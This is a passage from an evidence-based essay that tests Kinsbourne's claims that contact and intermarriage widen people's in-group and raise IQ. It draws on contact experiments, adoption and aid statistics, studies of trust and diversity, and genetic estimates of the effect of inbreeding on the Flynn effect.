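To test whether contact itself changes people, researchers have to control who meets whom. Mousa, in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), did this with Christian amateur footballers whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many Iraqi Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa recruited 42 Christian teams for a two-month league and randomly assigned each one either three Muslim players or three more Christians.

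The league's conditions were close to ideal for reducing prejudice. Gordon Allport had argued that contact does this when people meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it and have the approval of their authorities. Teammates satisfy most of these conditions automatically, and local Christian leaders supported the league. The Muslim players had also all fled the Islamic State, an experience they shared with the Christians.

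The Christians on mixed teams became friendlier to Muslims in the league. They were 26 percentage points more likely than other Christians to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. Six months later they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. Part of that difference came from old teammates staying together, but 15 per cent of the mixed teams had recruited new Muslim players.

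Mousa then looked for effects outside football. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car, and invited them to a mixed dinner with dancing. The Christians with Muslim teammates were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or come to the dinner, and they were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours. But they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary, so the league may have changed their general opinions without changing how they treated Muslims they hadn't met.

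The players may have come to see Muslims in the league as fellow footballers, much as the Lancaster students did with the Liverpool supporter. On this reading, a Muslim restaurant owner in Mosul remained an outsider, like the person in the plain shirt.

Contact can also have bad effects. In Lebanon, Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) compared contact with lessons designed to build empathy. After contact, they found signs that members of the dominant group had had negative experiences and felt their status was threatened. The lessons modestly reduced prejudice without harmful effects on behaviour, but there was no sign that the participants' parents adopted the new attitudes.

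Older research on contact was more encouraging, but little of it could show cause and effect over time. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* covers hundreds of studies, but only 27 were experiments that followed people for at least a day, and only 11 of those concerned racial or ethnic groups. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, combined 41 newer experiments whose researchers had announced in advance what they would measure, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. According to Phillips (2026), in *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, these experiments had nearly 40,000 participants in total, and about half the countries were in the Global South.

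The average benefit was about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 54th. Face-to-face programmes that met all of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest. Lowe also found, as Mousa had in Iraq, that contact improves how people treat the out-group members they have met more than how they treat the out-group as a whole.

That limit is a serious problem for Kinsbourne, because his in-group expands only if one person picked at random becomes more likely to count another as "us". Suppose a migrant comes to see 200 new colleagues and neighbours that way. In a world of eight billion people, that barely changes the likelihood. For mixing to have the effect he predicts, her warmth has to extend to people she will never meet. Mousa found one hint of how that might happen. Players on mixed teams that reached the final did become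 more tolerant of Muslim strangers, while winning without Muslim teammates made little difference. She presents this result as exploratory, and it comes from only a few teams.

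## What records show about adoption, giving, trust and IQ

Only records can show whether the world has been changing as Kinsbourne thought, since an experiment is limited to particular groups, such as a football team changed by contact. He cites increases in international adoption, giving to foreign disaster victims, and IQ scores. International adoption was already falling when he wrote. Giving grew for some years, but for reasons that are hard to connect with anyone's in-group. IQ scores did rise, but intermarriage can explain very little of the increase.

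### International adoption

The annual number of international adoptions doubled between 1993 and 2004, according to *Parents are forced to look elsewhere* (Selman, 2017). It then began a long decline. *Global Statistics for Intercountry Adoption* (Selman, 2024), whose tables cover up to 25 receiving countries, records 45,482 adoptions in 2004 and 28,737 in 2010, a fall of 37 per cent. When Kinsbourne cited the "rise" in January 2011, the number had been falling for six years. The 2010 figure includes 1,090 children whom the United States admitted on humanitarian visas after the Haiti earthquake.

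By 2022 the total was 3,700. Americans adopted 22,988 foreign children in 2004 and 1,172 in fiscal year 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Intercountry Adoptions*. The following year's report gives 973.

Adoption figures are a weak guide to prejudice because they also depend on whether countries allow foreigners to adopt their children. The fall of more than 90 per cent happened mainly because countries stopped sending children. *International adoptions to the U.S. have slowed to a trickle* (Bates and Gramlich, 2025) reports that all five of the main countries of origin for American adoptions have restricted them. Guatemala halted its programme from 2008 because of concerns about corruption and child trafficking, and the number of Guatemalan children adopted by foreigners fell from 4,851 in 2007 to 58 in 2010. Over roughly the same period, adoptions from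 Ethiopia nearly tripled, from 1,534 in 2004 to 4,564 in 2009, which suggests that many families still wanted to adopt from abroad. Ethiopia introduced its own ban in 2018.

Inquiries have also found abuses in the earlier boom in international adoption. South Korea's truth commission found that agencies had falsely recorded children with known parents as abandoned orphans (Kim, 2025, *South Korea's Truth Commission Says Government Responsible for Fraud and Abuse*). Officials had treated foreign adoption as a cheap substitute for a welfare system. South Korea sent only 24 children abroad in 2025 (CNA, 2026, *South Korea vows truth over forced overseas adoptions*). A Swedish commission found confirmed trafficking cases in every decade from the 1970s to the 2000s and called for an end to international adoption (Oelofse, 2025, *Sweden urged to end international adoptions*). In June 2026, a Norwegian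 committee also found unlawful and unethical practices (Bufdir, 2026, *Government-appointed committee presents investigative report on inter-country adoptions to Norway*).

Adoption counts are poor evidence about prejudice in either direction, because they depend on how many children governments and agencies make available, and at what price, as well as on how many families want a foreign child. The median American agency charge in 2025 was $45,974. A wider in-group could even reduce the number of adoptions, because a Swede who counts a Korean mother as "us" has more reason to object when an agency takes her child without her consent.

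### Giving to foreign disasters

The closest to a consistent series on private giving comes from ALNAP, a network of humanitarian organisations, but it combines wars with natural disasters. ALNAP's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2025* (2025) estimates that private donors gave $8.3 billion in 2023 and $7.0 billion in 2024, which was more than a third below the 2022 peak. The next edition revises the 2024 figure to $7.3 billion and puts 2025 at $6.8 billion, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Global humanitarian aid falls to decade low as donor funding shrinks*. It links the decline to giving returning to normal after the surge for Ukraine. The total rose because of a war and fell as the war's novelty wore off, so it is weak evidence about whether donors' in-groups were growing.

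Total humanitarian funding, most of it from governments, doubled between 2011 and 2017, so the trend was in line with Kinsbourne's essay for several years after it appeared. But OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 aid from the main donor governments at $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of their national income. That was 23.1 per cent less than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest annual fall on record. Humanitarian aid fell by 35.8 per cent to $15.5 billion.

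The United States alone accounted for three-quarters of the fall in total aid. Neither this fall nor the 32.7 per cent rise between 2019 and 2023 is good evidence of a large change in sympathy. The rise was largely a response to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and the totals include money that governments spend on refugees at home, which came to $23.0 billion in 2025.

Donations to individual disasters vary widely too. *Giving USA 2006*, an annual survey of American philanthropy, estimated that Americans gave $1.92 billion for the Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, and $0.15 billion for the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, which killed more than 70,000. They gave $5.3 billion after that year's Gulf Coast hurricanes, which killed about 2,000. Americans favoured their compatriots, but they also gave about four times as much per death for the tsunami as for the earthquake,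 although both disasters struck foreigners.

News coverage probably explains part of such gaps. Brown and Minty (2008), in *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving after the 2004 Tsunami*, found that each extra minute of coverage on the American evening news raised a typical relief agency's donations by about 13 per cent of its daily average. Governments respond to coverage as well. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 disasters and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympics or other big news, a difference that the victims' being foreign can't explain.

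A fair test of Kinsbourne's claim would be to compare similar disasters, with similar coverage, several decades apart, and see whether the share of giving that went abroad had risen. Annual totals don't allow this comparison.

### Trust in diverse places

Surveys of trust address the question more directly. If living among people from other groups makes them part of "us", residents of diverse places should trust one another at least as much as people elsewhere do.

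In *E Pluribus Unum* (2007), the political scientist Robert Putnam reported the opposite from a survey of about 30,000 Americans. People in more diverse communities trusted their neighbours less, including neighbours of their own ethnic group. They also had fewer close friends and were less likely to volunteer or give to charity. Putnam called this "hunkering down". The result is awkward for Kinsbourne, but also for anyone who expects diversity to bring members of each group closer together, since people seemed to withdraw from their own group too.

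Abascal and Baldassarri (2015), in *Love Thy Neighbor?*, reanalysed the same survey and attributed much of the pattern to differences in who lives in diverse places. Black and Hispanic Americans make up more of the population there, and they report less trust on average wherever they live. Poverty and residential turnover also matter. After the researchers allowed for such differences, the remaining link with diversity was mainly that white people reported less trust when more of their neighbours were non-white.

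The broadest evidence comes from Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov (2020), who combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies in *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust*. Trust was lower on average where diversity was higher. This link was stronger for trust in neighbours and when researchers measured diversity close to people's homes. But the average correlation was only about −0.03, so diversity accounts for less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the variation in trust. I think this is evidence against a quick, automatic widening of the in-group, but hardly evidence that mixing destroys trust.

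Most of these studies compare places at one time, whereas Kinsbourne wrote about a change over generations. Putnam thought the loss of trust was a short-run effect, and that immigrant societies eventually build a broader sense of "we". For example, religion had once divided white Americans much more sharply than it did by 2007.

The usual survey question, whether "most people" can be trusted, also means different things in different countries. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, compared the answers in 51 countries with how far people trusted particular groups, such as neighbours and foreigners. In China and other countries with a Confucian tradition, people tended to take "most people" to mean those close to them, while in richer countries the phrase usually included more strangers. A country can therefore score high on the standard question even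 if its people have a small in-group.

### Hybrid vigour and heterozygote advantage

Kinsbourne begins the genetic half of the essay by mistakenly writing that hybrid vigour "is also called heterozygote advantage". Heterozygote advantage is only one possible cause of hybrid vigour.

People inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and someone whose two copies differ is heterozygous for that gene. Heterozygote advantage means that having two different versions is better than having two copies of the same version. The standard example is the sickle-cell variant, one copy of which protects against malaria, while two cause a serious disease.

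The other main cause of hybrid vigour is that hybrids mask harmful recessive variants, which do damage only when an organism inherits two copies. Suppose one inbred strain of maize has two faulty copies of gene A, and another has two faulty copies of gene B. A cross between them has one working copy of each gene, so it grows better than either parent, even though neither gene works better with one faulty copy than with two working ones.

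The distinction matters for Kinsbourne's argument. If heterozygote advantage were the main cause, children might keep doing better the more their parents differed. With masking, greater differences between parents bring no further benefit once a child has a working copy of every gene.

In humans the evidence favours masking. Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Associations of autozygosity with a broad range of human phenotypes*, studied more than 1.4 million people and linked inbreeding to apparently harmful differences in 32 of 100 traits. Long stretches of DNA identical on both copies predicted these differences, but matching copies of common variants did not. This suggests that the variants responsible are mostly rare, as harmful recessive variants tend to be. Variants with a heterozygote advantage instead tend to become common, because their carriers do well.

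### Did outbreeding cause the Flynn effect?

Michael Mingroni's *The secular rise in IQ* (2004) and *Resolving the IQ Paradox* (2007) made a much fuller case than Kinsbourne did. Mingroni started from a puzzle. Genetic differences account for much of the variation in IQ within a generation, which seems to leave the environment little influence, yet average scores rose far too quickly for natural selection to be the cause.

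Mingroni's solution was that genes can combine differently without any variant becoming more or less common. When people leave small, isolated villages and marry outsiders, their children are less likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful variant. Average IQ could then rise within a generation or two. He pointed out that height, another highly heritable trait, had also increased. His theory mostly concerns people moving and marrying within their own countries, so even if it were right, it would not show that marriage between ethnic groups had raised anyone's IQ.

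Dickens and Flynn (2001) offer another solution to the puzzle in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, arguing that genes and environments reinforce each other. A child who finds reading slightly easier reads more, gets more encouragement and ends up in a better class. Heritability estimates count the whole difference as genetic, although the books and teaching caused much of it. If everyone then gets more books and teaching, average scores can rise a great deal.

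Inbreeding lowers scores most on the tests that best measure general intelligence, meaning whatever different mental tests have in common. In his 2011 reply to Mingroni, Woodley argued that less inbreeding should therefore have raised scores most on those tests, but the Flynn effect tends to be weaker on them. For example, inbreeding lowered vocabulary scores more than those on any other subtest among the Japanese children whom William Schull and James Neel studied. But American children gained only about 4 points on vocabulary between 1947 and 2002, compared with 24 on "similarities", which asks how two things are alike, according to Flynn's *What Is Intelligence?* (2007). The pattern isn't perfect, because inbreeding also lowered the Japanese children's similarities scores considerably.

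Comparing full brothers is a cleaner test of whether outbreeding caused the Flynn effect. They have the same parents, so outbreeding gives the younger one no expected advantage. If outbreeding were the cause, scores should rise from one family to the next but not from older to younger brothers.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) tested this with Norwegian conscription records in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*. Among men born between 1962 and 1991, average scores rose until about the 1975 birth cohort and then fell. Comparisons between brothers showed the same rise and fall. Brothers have the same parents, so something other than the parents' relatedness must have changed between their childhoods. The records begin late in the Flynn effect, so they can't rule out a genetic contribution in earlier decades such as the 1920s, but they show that scores can rise without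 one.

Schooling is probably part of the explanation. Norway lengthened compulsory education from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change at different times. Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, used the differences in timing to estimate that an extra year of school raised young men's IQ by 3.7 points.

### How much could less inbreeding add?

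Findings from Joshi and colleagues (2015) can be used to put a limit on the genetic effect. In *Directional dominance on stature and cognition in diverse human populations*, they combined genetic data on about 350,000 people, with cognitive scores for some of them. People whose DNA indicated that their parents were more closely related were shorter on average and scored lower on general cognitive ability. For the child of first cousins, the estimated reductions were 1.2 cm in height and 0.3 standard deviations in cognitive ability, or about 4.5 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15.

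Geneticists measure inbreeding with a coefficient, F. It is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same copy in a shared ancestor of their parents. For the child of first cousins, F is 1/16, or 0.0625. If the cost rises in proportion to F, then:

IQ cost = (4.5 ÷ 0.0625) × F = 72 × F

A population that ended inbreeding could therefore gain at most 72 IQ points times its average F. The table compares the gain with a Flynn effect of three points a decade, on the assumption that all the other parents are unrelated.

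| Children whose parents are first cousins | Average F | Most that ending inbreeding could add | Equivalent period of the Flynn effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0625 | 4.5 points | 15 years |
| Half | 0.03125 | 2.25 points | 7.5 years |
| One in ten | 0.00625 | 0.45 points | 1.5 years |
| One in a hundred | 0.000625 | 0.045 points | About 2 months |

The second row is close to the situation in Pakistan. *The prevalence and demographic characteristics of consanguineous marriages in Pakistan* (Hussain and Bittles, 1998) reports that about 60 per cent of marriages there were between relatives, and more than 80 per cent of those were between first cousins. Cousin marriage was far less common in most of the Western countries where researchers first documented the Flynn effect.

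Mingroni could object that cousin marriages aren't the only source of inbreeding, since everyone in an isolated village may be distantly related in several ways. The Hutterites, a North American religious community descended from a small number of founders, are an extreme case. *Estimation of Variance Components of Quantitative Traits in Inbred Populations* (Abney, McPeek and Ober, 2000) gives their average inbreeding coefficient (F) as 0.034. If a whole country had started out as inbred as the Hutterites, ending its inbreeding would produce a one-time gain of about 2.4 IQ points.

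For falling inbreeding to add three IQ points every decade, average F would have to fall by 3 ÷ 72, or about 0.042, each decade, and by 0.42 over a century. The child of a brother and sister has an F of only 0.25. Even if the effect of inbreeding were 50% larger than Joshi and colleagues estimated, the population would have had to begin the century more inbred than if everybody's parents had been siblings.

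### Marriage between ethnic groups

This calculation favors Kinsbourne's argument, because ending inbreeding doesn't require marrying into another ethnic group. A Norwegian can avoid marrying a cousin by marrying an unrelated Norwegian.

A harmful recessive variant might make up one in a thousand copies of a gene in one group and be absent from another. If two unrelated people from the first group have a child, the chance that the child inherits two copies is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If the parents are first cousins, the chance is about 63 in a million, because both may have inherited the variant from the same grandparent. If one parent comes from the second group, the chance is zero. Marrying an unrelated person from the same group instead of a cousin therefore prevents about 62 of every 63 cases, and marrying into the other group prevents only one more.

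Intermarriage helps more when a harmful variant is common in one group. About one in 25 people of northern European descent carries a variant that causes cystic fibrosis, and about one child in 2,500 has the disease. Having a partner from a population where those variants are rare greatly reduces the risk to a carrier's children. But avoiding an uncommon disease in some families would barely change a population's average IQ.

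The best direct evidence for Kinsbourne may be a study from Hawaii, *The ubiquity of g* (Nagoshi and Johnson, 1986). It found somewhat higher test scores among the children of marriages between people of European and Japanese descent than among children whose parents came from the same group. One sample from one state can't rule out that the couples who intermarried were unusual in other ways. A much larger study, preferably one that also measured the parents' abilities, would be needed to show that the parents' different ancestry had raised their children's scores.
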